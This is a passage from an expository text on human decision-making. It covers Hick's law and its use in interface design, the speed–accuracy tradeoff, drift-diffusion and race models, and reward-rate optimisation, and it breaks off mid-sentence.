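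Comparing every pair of items can take far longer than the Hick–Hyman law predicts. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of n.

| Items | Looks to find one in an unordered list (average) | Halving steps in an ordered list | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 4 | 120 |
| 32 | 16.5 | 5 | 496 |

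The last column applies to someone who compares every pair, for example to find two items that match. A person who wants the best item can instead compare each new item with the best so far, which takes 31 comparisons for 32 items. This shortcut works only if the person can say which of two items is better without knowing about the rest.

### The law in interface design

Stuart Card, Allen Newell and colleagues brought Hick's law into human–computer interaction in the early 1980s. They described it as the time a person takes to decide among a set of choices, which is much broader than what Hick or Hyman had tested. Design guides now treat it as a general rule. Laws of UX's *Hick's Law*, for instance, advises designers to minimise choices when response times are critical, and its example is the Google homepage, which shows little besides a search box.

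Liu and colleagues argue that this is a misuse. They briefly interviewed professors who teach the law, one of whom said, "I teach it but I don't feel 100% comfortable about talking about it". They also reviewed interface studies that relied on Hick's formula and found that most had measured something else, usually the time people took to find an item. One study used the formula to estimate how fast novices would type on a 27-key on-screen keyboard, but when MacKenzie and colleagues later tested novices, the times did not follow a logarithm.

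Liu and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command, timing only the delay before the finger or pointer moved. In the first, on a tablet, this delay rose by 32 ms per bit when people always used the same finger and by 8 ms per bit when the command also determined which finger to use. In the second, with a mouse, it rose by 4 ms per bit. At these rates, going from two commands to 32, an increase of four bits, would add between 16 and 128 ms. The same increase adds 612 ms on G. C.'s line.

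They attribute this to compatibility between signal and response. Item 4 lights up when the user should select item 4, and nobody designs a menu in which that signal means "select item 10". They conclude that designers can usually treat choice reaction time as constant, but the evidence supports this only for highlighted items. Most menus don't highlight the item a user wants, so a long menu may still slow users down for other reasons.

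In a separate argument, Liu and colleagues grant the designers' premise that the law applies. If a website has to show 32 cars, the designer can put them all on one page, spread them at random over four pages of eight, or sort them by colour into four groups of eight.

With one page, the user makes one choice among 32 items, which is 5 bits and takes a + 5b.

With random pages, a choice among the eight cars on a page takes a + 3b. The user doesn't know which page holds the right car and goes through 2.5 of the four pages on average, so the total is 2.5 × (a + 3b), or 2.5a + 7.5b.

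With colours, the user first chooses among four colours (a + 2b) and then among eight cars (a + 3b). The total is 2a + 5b.

G. C.'s values, 212 ms for a and 153 ms for b, turn these into times:

| Arrangement | Formula | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One page of 32 | a + 5b | 977 ms |
| Four random pages | 2.5a + 7.5b | 1,678 ms |
| Four colours | 2a + 5b | 1,189 ms |

The law predicts that the single page is fastest. Sorting by colour doesn't reduce the information, since 2 bits plus 3 bits is still 5 bits, and the second response adds another 212 ms. The same holds for any number of levels. Five successive choices between two halves would take 5a + 5b, or 1,825 ms. A designer who believes the law should therefore show everything at once, which is the opposite of what the guides recommend.

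Five bits is more than Hyman tested, but people usually respond faster than the law predicts when there are many options, so correcting for this would favour the single page even more.

Liu and colleagues still think, as nearly any designer would, that a page of 32 cars is not easy to use, and they defend grouping on other grounds. If users scan the cars one by one, the time grows in proportion to the number of cars, and categories let them skip most of the list. On one page, they look at 16.5 cars on average. With four colours, they look at an average of 2.5 headings and then 4.5 cars, seven looks in all. If each look took a quarter of a second, a figure chosen only for illustration, the time would drop from 4.1 to about 1.8 seconds. That saving would easily exceed the time needed for an extra response.

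Splitting the cars randomly into pages doesn't help a user who scans them, because the average is still 16.5 looks, plus the page turns. It could help a user who compares every pair, since four pages of eight contain 112 pairs instead of 496, and comparing the best car from each page adds only six more.

From this reasoning Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should always split items that fall into categories. They assume that selection time in any real interface grows faster than logarithmically with the number of items, because real interfaces take more time than Hick's task. But a task can take longer without its time growing faster with the number of items, and in their own reanalysis time barely grew at all. When an item is highlighted and people respond at once, a category page adds a response without saving any time.

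Short lists are another exception. Finding an item among four on one page takes 2.5 looks on average, but it takes three if the items are split into two categories of two. The categories must also match what the user has in mind. A user who opens the wrong colour first looks through eight cars unnecessarily, which cancels most of the 9.5 looks saved by sorting the 32 cars.

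## The speed–accuracy tradeoff

A person facing the same signals and the same number of choices can decide faster by accepting more mistakes, as Hick's subjects did when hurried. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy tradeoff and describe it with a curve of one person's accuracy at each decision time on one task. Someone who averages 400 ms with 5% errors is at one point on the curve, and could probably have averaged 350 ms with more errors or 500 ms with fewer.

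### Patterns that resemble a tradeoff

Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014), in *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, define the tradeoff as a change in speed and accuracy at a given difficulty. When a task gets harder, people usually become both slower and less accurate. In an experiment that mixes easy and hard items, the slow answers will therefore tend to be the wrong ones, and an analyst who ignored difficulty might conclude that taking more time makes people less accurate.

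Differences between people can also be a misleading guide to how speed affects one person's accuracy. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, participants took 2.27 seconds on average and answered 67.4% of items correctly, and the slower ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.57). But accuracy depended both on how much evidence a person wanted before answering and on how good that person's evidence was, so the slow participants would not necessarily perform like the fast ones if they hurried.

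Practice also hides the tradeoff, since people get both faster and more accurate as they learn a task. Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* that learning has the same effect as making the task easier. To isolate the tradeoff, an experimenter has to keep the person, the items and the level of practice the same and change only the time pressure.

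### Measuring the curve

In 1911, V. A. C. Henmon made the first attempt to measure how accuracy varies with decision speed. Over many sessions, ten people judged which of two lines, 20.3 mm and 20.0 mm long, was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by reaction time and compared the accuracy of fast and slow ones. Garrett found the same relation in a 1922 dissertation and named it the "speed-accuracy relation". According to Heitz, researchers then paid it little attention for nearly three decades.

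Henmon found that accuracy and time were related, but Swensson (1972), in *The elusive tradeoff*, notes that Henmon's fastest and slowest answers both contained more errors than those in between. Sorting answers by speed after the fact doesn't control why some of them were slow. Heitz simulated an experiment with three deadlines in which accuracy rose from 50% to 70% to 90% as people got more time. Within a single deadline, accuracy could rise, stay level or fall with reaction time, depending only on whether errors were faster or slower than correct answers.

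Later researchers therefore moved people along the curve deliberately. The easiest way is to tell them to be quick or to be careful, as Howell and Kreidler did in 1963. The usual instruction, to be both fast and accurate, sets conflicting goals. Ward Edwards joked that "a computing machine would reject as insoluble a problem presented with such instructions". Even clear instructions are vague about how fast people should be. Heitz adds that people drift back towards their natural pace and seem unable to maintain more than about three distinct tradeoffs between speed and accuracy.

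Payoffs set the tradeoff more exactly than instructions do. Paul Fitts gave subjects one point for a fast correct answer and took one away for a slow wrong answer. To encourage speed, he took away half a point for a slow correct answer and a tenth of a point for a fast wrong one. To encourage accuracy, he swapped those two penalties. People shifted along the speed–accuracy curve even without spoken instructions.

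Pachella dropped the points and kept only a time limit, with a tone or message to tell people when they missed it. Experimenters often use five to eight limits, chosen to span the times people take without one. People tend to guess when the limit is too short, and a limit that is too long has little effect.

Instructions, payoffs and deadlines let people prepare to answer hastily. In the response-signal method, which Reed introduced in 1973, people must wait for a cue that comes at an unpredictable moment and then answer at once. They therefore prepare the same way for every trial, and only the processing time varies. Dambacher and Hübner later tested the same people on the same task with both deadlines and response signals. The two speed–accuracy curves agreed closely, though performance was somewhat lower with the signal, perhaps because people also had to watch for it.

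### The shape of the curve

Researchers commonly fit these data with a formula that Heitz traces to Wickelgren's work of 1977. Up to a reaction time δ, accuracy stays at chance. After that,

accuracy = chance + λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ)))

where t is the reaction time. The intercept δ is the shortest time at which a person can do better than guess. The rate β sets how quickly accuracy then climbs, and λ is the most it can gain over chance, so chance + λ is the ceiling.

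In a hypothetical choice between two answers, the intercept is 300 ms, the ceiling is 97% correct, and every 50 ms halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. The person is right 50% of the time at 300 ms, 74% at 350 ms, 85% at 400 ms, 91% at 450 ms and 94% at 500 ms. The first extra 50 ms adds 24 percentage points, and the fourth adds three.

Measuring accuracy at only one speed can't show which part of the speed–accuracy curve differs between people. Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low working memory capacity in the experiment with rows such as HHSHH. On rows with mismatched letters, the two groups' curves had the same intercept and approached about the same ceiling, but the low-capacity group's curve rose more slowly. The groups would have looked equal under a generous time limit but quite different under a moderate one.

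Swensson's data show all three parts of the curve. His volunteers saw a rectangle so nearly square that it was hard to tell which way it leaned, and answered by lifting the left or right finger. They earned money for correct answers and paid $1.38 for every second they took. When they guessed as soon as they saw something appear, they took about 200 ms, but their accuracy did not rise above chance until roughly 300 ms. This left a dead time of 80 to 100 ms in which they knew a shape was there but could not yet use any information about its direction.

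After that, the rise in accuracy depended on the shapes. One subject, E.K., reached about 2% errors at 364 ms with one pair of rectangles. With a more similar pair, he needed 465 ms to reach 3% and could not get below that. In some sessions the penalty for an error was larger than the penalty for 5 seconds of delay, and he slowed to an average of as much as 830 ms, but his accuracy did not improve.

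In *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, Pew (1969) found a simpler rule across a wide variety of tasks. The logarithm of the odds of being right rises linearly with reaction time. Under this rule, the odds can grow without limit. Swensson fitted it and three other formulas to his data, and all four fitted well. The formulas differed substantially only at very high or very low error rates, where he had few measurements, so a good fit in the middle of the curve is weak evidence about its ends.

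Pew's line gives a rough way to compare people who chose different speeds. The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* has three imaginary participants who look for an English pea among sugar snap peas. Amy takes 422 ms and is right 88% of the time. Rich takes 467 ms and George takes 517 ms, and both are right 95% of the time. Rich clearly beats George, but Amy and Rich are harder to rank. If we assume an intercept of 300 ms for everyone, Amy's log odds rise by 16 per second, Rich's by 18 and George's by 14. Amy and Rich are then almost on the same line and differ mostly in how long they were willing to wait. A different intercept would change these figures, so one point per person isn't enough for a reliable comparison.

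### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

The usual explanation of the curve began as a method for inspecting goods. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald worked out how to decide whether to reject a batch of products while testing as few items as possible. The inspector updates the odds after each item and stops once they pass a limit set in advance. Alan Turing independently developed similar ideas.

The 1958 card task, in which people decide whether cards come from a source with two Ps for every Q or one with equal numbers of each, works the same way. A P is 4/3 times as likely to come from the first source as from the second, and a Q is 2/3 times as likely. Someone who starts at even odds multiplies them by 4/3 for every P and by 2/3 for every Q. By Wald's approximation, stopping at odds of 9 to 1 takes about 30 cards on average and gives 10% errors, while stopping at 99 to 1 takes nearly 80 cards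 and gives 1%. Each card provides the same evidence in both cases, so the differences in speed and accuracy come only from the stopping point.

In 1960 Stone applied this idea to reaction times, assuming that a person looking at a signal takes many tiny samples of it. The drift-diffusion model is the version in which the samples arrive continuously. It describes a choice between two answers, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is moving left or right.

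At the start the person leans neither way, so the running total of evidence, x, is zero. Evidence for "right" pushes the total up and evidence for "left" pushes it down. Over each short interval dt the total changes by

dx = A dt + c dW

The drift rate A is the average change in the total per unit of time, which is large when the dots clearly move one way and small when they barely do. The second term is random noise of size c, from the screen or the person's own nervous system. When the total reaches an upper or lower decision threshold, the person commits to the matching answer. If the dots are moving right, the total tends to climb, but noise sometimes carries it to the lower threshold first, and the person makes an error.

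A low threshold is quick to reach and easy to reach by accident. A high one takes longer, and the noise has more time to average out. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, give formulas for both effects:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2az))

mean decision time = z · tanh(az)

Here a is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, (A/c)², and z is the threshold expressed as the time the total would take to reach it without noise. tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. Reaction time is the decision time plus a fixed time for seeing the signal and moving the finger.

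With a at 4 per second, the formulas give these values:

| Threshold z | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 s | 0.90 s | 0.07% |
| 0.60 s | 0.59 s | 0.8% |
| 0.30 s | 0.25 s | 8.3% |
| 0.15 s | 0.08 s | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 s cuts the decision time by more than half and makes errors ten times as common. At lower thresholds, saving the same amount of time adds many more errors. Going from 0.9 to 0.6 s saves 0.31 seconds and adds less than one error per hundred decisions, while going from 0.3 to 0.15 s saves 0.17 seconds and adds about fifteen. The best threshold in this table depends on how harmful errors are and how valuable time is.

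The model also distinguishes the tradeoff from patterns that resemble it. If the dots become harder to read, so that the drift rate halves while the threshold stays the same, the decision time rises from 0.59 s to 1.00 s and the error rate from 0.8% to 8.3%. Hurrying by halving the threshold gives the same 8.3% error rate, but the decision time falls to 0.25 s. If practice doubles the original drift rate, the decision time falls to 0.30 s, with almost no errors.

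The spread of reaction times supports this account, as do average times and error rates. In the model, a lower drift rate delays the slowest answers about four times as much as the fastest ones, whereas a higher threshold delays them only about twice as much. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, had people judge moving dots. They could explain the effect of harder dots by changing only the drift rate, and the effect of instructions to be fast or accurate by changing only the distance between the thresholds. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analysed six models of two-way choices and showed that all but one reduce to drift-diffusion, which is the most accurate procedure for a given speed.

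The simple form of the model predicts the same average time for errors and correct answers, which is rarely the case. It also predicts that a high enough threshold can make errors as rare as one likes, but E.K.'s error rate stayed at 3%. Ratcliff and McKoon let the drift rate and the starting point vary from trial to trial. Errors are then slower than correct answers if the drift rate varies a lot, and faster if the starting point does. Variable drift also explains why accuracy can have a limit, because on some trials the evidence favors the wrong answer on average and waiting doesn't help.

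Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage decisions between two options, with average reaction times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. The engineer's ten-minute review of refund code falls well outside those limits, so the formulas above don't apply to it.

### Guesses and inner deadlines

People could also produce a smooth speed–accuracy curve without accumulating evidence. In 1966 Ollman proposed that on each trial a person either guesses at once or works the answer out in full, and guesses more often when hurrying. If guesses take 200 ms and are right half the time, and full decisions take 350 ms and are always right, a person who guesses on 20% of trials averages 320 ms with 10% errors. When accuracy is plotted against mean time, other mixtures also fall on a straight line between always guessing and always deciding in full.

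Yellott (1971), in *Correction for fast guessing and the speed-accuracy tradeoff in choice reaction time*, found a way to test this. Guesses are as likely to be right as wrong, so they add the same total time to the correct answers as to the errors, and subtracting one from the other removes them:

time of a full decision = (P₁T₁ − P₂T₂) / (P₁ − P₂)

P₁ and T₁ are the proportion and average time of correct answers, and P₂ and T₂ are those of errors. In the example, 90% of answers are correct and take 333 ms on average, while 10% are errors and take 200 ms on average. The formula correctly gives 350 ms. Yellott ran three experiments in which accuracy ranged from chance to nearly perfect, and the corrected time barely changed. This suggests that his subjects mixed guesses with full decisions, and that the full decisions took the same time however much the subjects hurried.

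Yellott's subjects told colours apart, however, and Heitz thinks the task was so easy that they could meet the deadlines only by guessing. Swensson used nearly square rectangles because people can answer partway through a hard judgment. At first his seven male subjects seemed to support Ollman, because they either guessed or judged the shapes fully and did almost nothing in between. When the pay for a correct answer fell far enough, they stopped looking and followed a fixed rule, such as always pressing "left", for an average of 77 to 239 trials in a row. They went back to judging the shapes when the pay rose.

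Most of the seven men made about 10% errors even when they were judging rather than guessing, although each had made only 1 or 2% without time pressure. Ollman's model could explain these errors as guesses only if between 26% and 96% of the scattered guesses took longer than 250 ms. For six of the men, fewer than 0.3% of the obvious guesses took that long.

Swensson suspected that dead time explained the lack of answers at intermediate speeds and accuracies. Time cost subjects $1.38 a second, so they lost about 14 cents looking at the shape before they learned anything from it, which made a half-careful answer a poor choice. When he made the first 250 or 300 ms free in a further experiment, all three subjects gave answers at intermediate speeds and accuracies. He then estimated the share of guesses twice, once from how many more errors subjects made and once from how much time they saved.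 For one subject, T.M., the errors implied at most 12% guesses on average, while the time saved implied at least 24%, so guessing could not fully explain the faster answers. The same test contradicted the model, in which subjects speed up only by guessing more often, in most conditions for every subject who showed a tradeoff.

In Reed's response-signal experiment, nobody could answer before the cue, which ruled out fast guesses, yet accuracy still rose with time. People do guess, and guessing may account for nearly all of the tradeoff on easy tasks under strong time pressure, but it doesn't account for the tradeoff on hard tasks.

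Swensson offered another model, in which the person starts an inner timer on seeing the signal. If the answer comes before the timer runs out, the person gives it, and otherwise guesses. Hurrying means setting a shorter timer. If on some trials the answer never comes, waiting longer only delays the guess, which would explain E.K.'s ceiling. The model also explains why errors were sometimes slow. The errors of another subject, W.L., were 167 ms slower than his correct answers in his most accurate sessions, but 41 ms faster in his quickest ones.

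Heitz objects that an internal deadline would produce late errors, while many experiments find early ones. Swensson had proposed that the timer could also produce early errors if it were set shorter than the minimum time needed for a judgment. But he conceded that the model can fit almost any data unless researchers first specify how the timer and the judgment vary. Accumulation models in which drift and starting point can vary account for both early and late errors and predict the shape of the full distribution of response times, which is the main reason most researchers prefer them.

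In a related model, evidence still accumulates, but the threshold falls as a deadline approaches, so the person always answers in time. Answers just before the deadline should then be little better than guesses. According to Standage, Wang and colleagues, Karsilar and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found only a slight decline in accuracy. A model with a fixed threshold described the data well.

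### Hurry and the quality of evidence

In the standard account, a hurried person receives the same evidence but decides on less of it. Early brain imaging fitted this account. In *The neural basis of the speed–accuracy tradeoff*, Bogacz, Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed three studies in which people saw a cue to be quick or careful before making a judgment. A cue to be quick raised activity in areas that prepare actions, and none of the studies found a change in areas that process visual information. The raised activity could mean that the decision starts closer to the threshold, which in the model has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Brain scans are too coarse to follow single nerve cells, though, so they could have missed a change in how cells handle the evidence.

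In 2012 Richard Heitz and Jeffrey Schall recorded from single cells in monkeys that searched a display under different deadlines. According to Hanks et al. (2014), the deadlines changed the resting activity of visual cells, the strength of their responses, and how fast activity built up in the cells that trigger movement. Schall told Medical Xpress (2012) that the brain analyses identical information differently under pressure for speed. Activity in the prefrontal cells was higher when the monkeys had to be fast. The standard models did not predict this, but Heitz and Schall showed how to modify them to fit.

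Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, reached a similar conclusion from human behaviour. When they stressed speed, the quality of the evidence fell along with the threshold. They found this with two accumulation models and with a test that relied on neither.

Experiments differ on whether instructions to hurry change the drift rate. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* describes two of them. Voss and colleagues found that in a colour task, the instructions changed the threshold and the time for seeing and responding, but not the drift rate. Starns and colleagues found that all three changed in a recognition memory task. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, the data were about 14 times more probable if instructions did not change the drift rate than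 if they did. In *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow ("good enough") processing*, a study of spoken sentence comprehension, a model in which instructions changed only the threshold also did better.

Practice may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and Rowe, as summarised by Standage, Wang and colleagues, found that stressing accuracy raised both the threshold and the drift rate while people were learning a task, but only the threshold once they had learned it. Guessing may explain more of the disagreement. A few fast guesses among genuine decisions lower accuracy, and an analyst whose model doesn't allow for them could mistake that drop for a sign of poorer evidence.

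The drift rate is hard to interpret. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency*, argue that it mostly measures how efficiently people accumulate evidence, not how fast. In the formulas above, only the ratio of drift to noise affects the error rate, so a lower drift rate under time pressure could mean that people take in less signal or more noise.

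Recent work such as *The samplr package* still attributes the tradeoff primarily to the threshold, and then to changes in the time for seeing and responding and in the drift rate. But even a modest drop in the drift rate would matter. If hurrying also lowers the drift rate by 20% (an illustrative figure) for the person who halves the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 s, errors rise to 12.8% instead of 8.3%, and the decision takes 0.28 s instead of 0.25 s.

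## Why more options take longer

A higher decision threshold explains why careful people are slow. It may also explain why reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Older explanations are that people can take in information only so fast, or that they search by repeatedly halving the possibilities. Another is that the delay comes from memory. Any good explanation should also account for the effect of practice and for why people respond very quickly when the same signal comes twice in a row.

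### Channels and halving

If people were channels of fixed capacity, as Hick proposed, the time per bit would be similar in every task. It was 153 ms for G. C., who named lamps, and close to zero for Leonard's subjects, who pressed the finger that vibrated. It also falls with practice. A fixed capacity also doesn't explain why people respond faster when a signal repeats, because repeats carry no less information than other signals.

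Hick suggested that people find the answer by repeatedly halving the possibilities, which takes three steps for eight lamps. This explanation fits less well when some lamps light up more often than others. In the earlier set of four lamps, one lights up 13 times in 16 and the others once each. The quickest procedure checks the common lamp first, taking one step for that lamp and two, three and three for the others. The average is 1.31 steps, while the entropy is only 0.99 bits. At G. C.'s rate, the difference would add about 50 ms, but Hyman's averages lay close to the entropy line.

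A communications engineer can close this gap by coding several signals together, so that one step covers several common signals in a row. But as Laming objected, people who answer one lamp at a time cannot do this.

The idea of a channel has returned in a looser form. In *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 99 people learn which of six keys was most likely to be rewarded for each image in a set of two, four or six. They measured how many bits of information each person's key presses gave about the image. With more images, the key presses gave more bits and people took longer to respond. An accumulation model fitted to the same data reproduced the rise in bits but not the rise in time. This mismatch is evidence against accumulation models in general only if the fitted model could raise its threshold as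 images were added.

*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025), a follow-up with four experiments, found that people used more bits when a correct answer could earn 2.5 cents than when it could earn 0.025 cents. If they had already been at full capacity, the higher pay could not have had this effect. In all four experiments, people also used fewer bits than would have earned them the most money. In the best-fitting model, each extra bit takes more mental effort than the last. A hard limit must exist, but these people had not reached it, since they still used more bits with seven images than with six.

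### A race between the options

*Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff* (Usher, Olami and McClelland, 2002) derives the logarithmic relationship between decision time and the number of options without assuming a limit on how fast people process information. In the model, each option has its own accumulator, a running total of the evidence for it, and all the totals start at zero.

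When a lamp lights up, the total for the correct key rises by 1 per unit of time on average. The totals for the wrong keys have no upward trend, but random noise moves every total up and down. The person presses the key whose total first reaches the threshold h.

The correct total takes h units of time on average to get there. Meanwhile a wrong total may get there by luck. With a threshold of 4.4 and one wrong key, this happens about 4% of the time. With nine wrong keys, all nine have to stay below the threshold, and the person is right only 73% of the time. The general formula is approximately

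accuracy ≈ [erf(√(h/2))]ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of options. The part in square brackets is the chance that one particular wrong total loses the race. It equals the share of a bell curve that lies within √h standard deviations of the middle. The exponent n − 1 is the number of wrong totals.

Extra options therefore lower accuracy unless the person raises the threshold. Usher and colleagues found that the rule

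h = 2.4 + 2 log₂ n

keeps accuracy within half a percentage point of 96% for any number of options from 2 to 10. The table compares this rule with a threshold that stays at 4.4, using the model's full formula.

| Options | Accuracy if the threshold stays at 4.4 | Threshold that keeps accuracy at about 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 89% | 6.4 |
| 8 | 77% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 9.0 |

The model's average reaction time is close to h, so it also rises by about 2 units each time the number of options doubles.

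The logarithm appears because the chance that a given wrong total wins falls exponentially as the threshold h rises, roughly as e^(−h/2). The chance of any error is therefore about (n − 1)e^(−h/2). To keep that chance constant, h has to rise by 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 units, each time the number of wrong options doubles. The rule above is steeper because going from two options to four triples the number of wrong ones.

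All this assumes that people keep their accuracy steady as options are added. Hick's procedure encouraged that. He had subjects practise with each number of lamps until they completed a block without errors, then took his data from the next block.

### Paying in errors instead of time

If a person can't take longer, the extra options cost accuracy. Usher and colleagues also worked out what happens when the person must answer at a set time and picks whichever total is highest. These are the model's accuracies at two times, in the same units:

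| Options | Guessing | Answer at time 1 | Answer at time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 87% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 82% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 79% |

With one unit of time, going from two options to five raises the error rate from 24% to 51%. Quadrupling the time lowers it to 8% with two options and 21% with five.

On this account, Hick's law results from the speed–accuracy tradeoff. When there are more options, people raise their decision threshold to avoid making more errors, which slows them down. Someone who accepted the extra errors could keep the same threshold and would not slow down.

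A calculation based on *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* shows that cutting errors from 4% to 2% takes about as much extra evidence as doubling the number of wrong options. With N equally likely options, the odds on the right one start at 1 to N − 1. To answer with 4% errors, a person needs odds of 24 to 1, so the evidence must multiply the starting odds by 24(N − 1). That factor is 24 for two options, 72 for four and 168 for eight, and the time needed grows with its logarithm. Answering with 2% errors requires odds of 49 to 1, which roughly doubles the factor.

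Hick's law can hold even if people don't aim for a constant error rate. In *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions*, simulated deciders used the best thresholds for a given weighting of errors against time. Their average decision time still rose linearly with log n, but the slope and intercept depended on the weighting. If people behave similarly, the milliseconds they take per bit partly reflect how much they mind being wrong.

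The simple race model reproduces the shape of Hick's curve but not its size. In the model, choosing among ten options takes 2.05 times as long as choosing between two (9.0 versus 4.4 units of time). Hick's times rose from 247 to 539 ms, a factor of 2.18, and they include the delays for seeing the lamp and pressing the key. Adding the same delay to both of the model's times would lower its ratio, as would requiring accuracy above 96%. Something besides a higher threshold therefore probably slowed Hick down.

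### Practice, repeats and memory

The race model can accommodate practice if practice improves the evidence and so raises the drift rate. Accuracy depends on the threshold multiplied by the drift rate. If the drift rate doubles, a threshold half as high gives the same accuracy, and the total reaches that threshold in a quarter of the time. The extra time per doubling of the options also falls to a quarter, so G. C.'s 153 ms per bit would become 38 ms. A very natural link between signal and response would flatten the line in the same way. But the model takes the drift rate as given and does not explain how practice changes it.

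Fast repeats are harder to explain with the race model, because every total starts from zero on every trial. Giving the last response a head start would make repeats faster and more accurate, but that assumption would have to be added to the model.

Darryl Schneider and John Anderson instead attribute the slowdown to memory. A person who sees a lamp has to recall which key goes with it, and other pairings interfere with recall. Frequent and recent use strengthens each pairing, which is why practice and repeats help. Similarly, people who have memorised several places where a character was seen take longer to confirm any one of them. If nothing arbitrary has to be recalled, as when people press with the finger that feels a vibration, extra options should add little time. The model reproduces Hick's law and the gains from practice, but it does not model the spread of reaction times, which accumulation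 models predict well.

With more lamps, each one lights less often, so adding options normally also reduces how often people use each pairing of lamp and response. To separate the two effects, van 't Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, had 24 people learn four keys for four colours and six keys for six shapes, or four for shapes and six for colours. Two items in each set appeared equally often and at matched intervals, whether the set had four items or six. Excluding immediate repeats, responses to these matched items were 52 ms slower in the larger set, and responses to the other items were 150 ms slower.

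The unmatched items went from one trial in four to one in eight, so each carried one more bit, and the 150 ms by which responses to them slowed is almost exactly G. C.'s added time per bit. Each matched item came up in one trial in four in both sets and so carried the same information, yet people still took 52 ms longer over it in the larger set. Either interference in memory or a raised threshold could produce that delay. The further 98 ms for the unmatched items fits the memory explanation, and as van 't Wout points out, it is not obvious how the race model would explain it.

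Responses to an immediate repeat were about 190 ms faster than responses to an item last seen two trials earlier. One second separated each response from the next signal, so the advantage was more than a brief after-effect of the last key press. Repeats also make responses look faster in small sets, because one trial in n is a repeat when n signals are equally likely. An advantage of 190 ms would lower the average by 95 ms with two signals and by 24 ms with eight. The 71 ms difference would be almost a quarter of G. C.'s slowing between two lamps and eight.

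With practice, the extra time people took with the larger set fell from 99 to 27 ms for the matched items. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the first third of the trials was left out, but it seemed to level off at about 28 ms. That is hard to reconcile with the model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, in which habit replaces slow evaluation of the options and the effect of their number disappears. Hyman's subjects still reacted more slowly with more lamps after 15,000 reactions each.

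Memory can't be the whole explanation either. In Kveraga's eye-movement experiment, people who had to look in the opposite direction from a target were slower when it could appear in more places. The same rule worked for two places or eight, so they had no extra pairings to remember.

Another model explains practice as learning what to expect, with beginners responding as if more lamps were possible than there are. In *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, a simulated observer watches noisy nerve signals, starts with beliefs about which messages are likely, and answers when its remaining uncertainty falls to half a bit. Its average time rises with the logarithm of the number of messages, without the elaborate coding that Laming had ruled out. Within each decision, the observer gains information quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight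 line across tasks doesn't imply a constant rate. But the model also predicts that the time for each signal rises in a straight line with how surprising it is, and people in Hyman's experiment responded to rare lamps much faster than that.

Brain measurements have done little to distinguish between these accounts. *DIANA, a Process-Oriented Model of Human Auditory Word Recognition* cites evidence that activity in a network involved in cognitive control rises with the entropy of a decision, but this is consistent with all of them. Model fits to behavioural data have been more useful, and they suggest that a higher threshold is only part of the explanation. In *Motor speed does not impact the drift rate*, larger sets of items were associated with higher thresholds, as the race model requires, but also with lower drift rates.

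Competition between options could be one reason for slower accumulation. Usher and McClelland's earlier model in *The time course of perceptual choice* includes this competition, with totals that leak and suppress one another, and also yields Hick's law. *Proximal procrastination of saccades* found that a second possible target delayed eye movements by about 40 ms, and tested whether each target started further from the threshold or the two slowed each other's accumulation. The data clearly favoured mutual slowing. But looking at either target was correct in that study, so the result may not carry over to tasks with one correct response.

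## How fast one ought to decide

The speed–accuracy curve shows which combinations of speed and accuracy a person can reach, but the best choice among them depends on what the person is trying to achieve. Someone who answers everything immediately makes too many errors, and someone who waits until nearly certain gets through too little. In the simplest case, the only aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible in the time available.

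### Correct decisions per minute

Suppose an inspector works through a long run of items and judges each one sound or faulty. Each correct answer earns a point, and an error earns nothing. The inspector's reward rate is the number of correct decisions per unit of time:

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (mean decision time + D)

The table gives correct decisions per minute for two values of D, the time per item that the inspector spends on things other than deciding, such as pressing a key and waiting for the next item. The figures come from the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence up to a threshold z. The squared signal-to-noise ratio a is again 4 per second.

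| Threshold z | Errors | D = 1.5 s | D = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.15 s | 23% | 29.2 | 79.4 |
| 0.30 s | 8.3% | 31.4 | 73.3 |
| 0.45 s | 2.7% | 30.3 | 63.1 |
| 0.60 s | 0.8% | 28.5 | 54.6 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.30 s with the longer D and 0.15 s with the shorter D. With the shorter D, an inspector who kept to a careful 0.60 s would score less than one who guessed without looking.

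Bogacz and colleagues proved in 2006 that exactly one threshold maximises the reward rate. In the model, the average time per correct decision is

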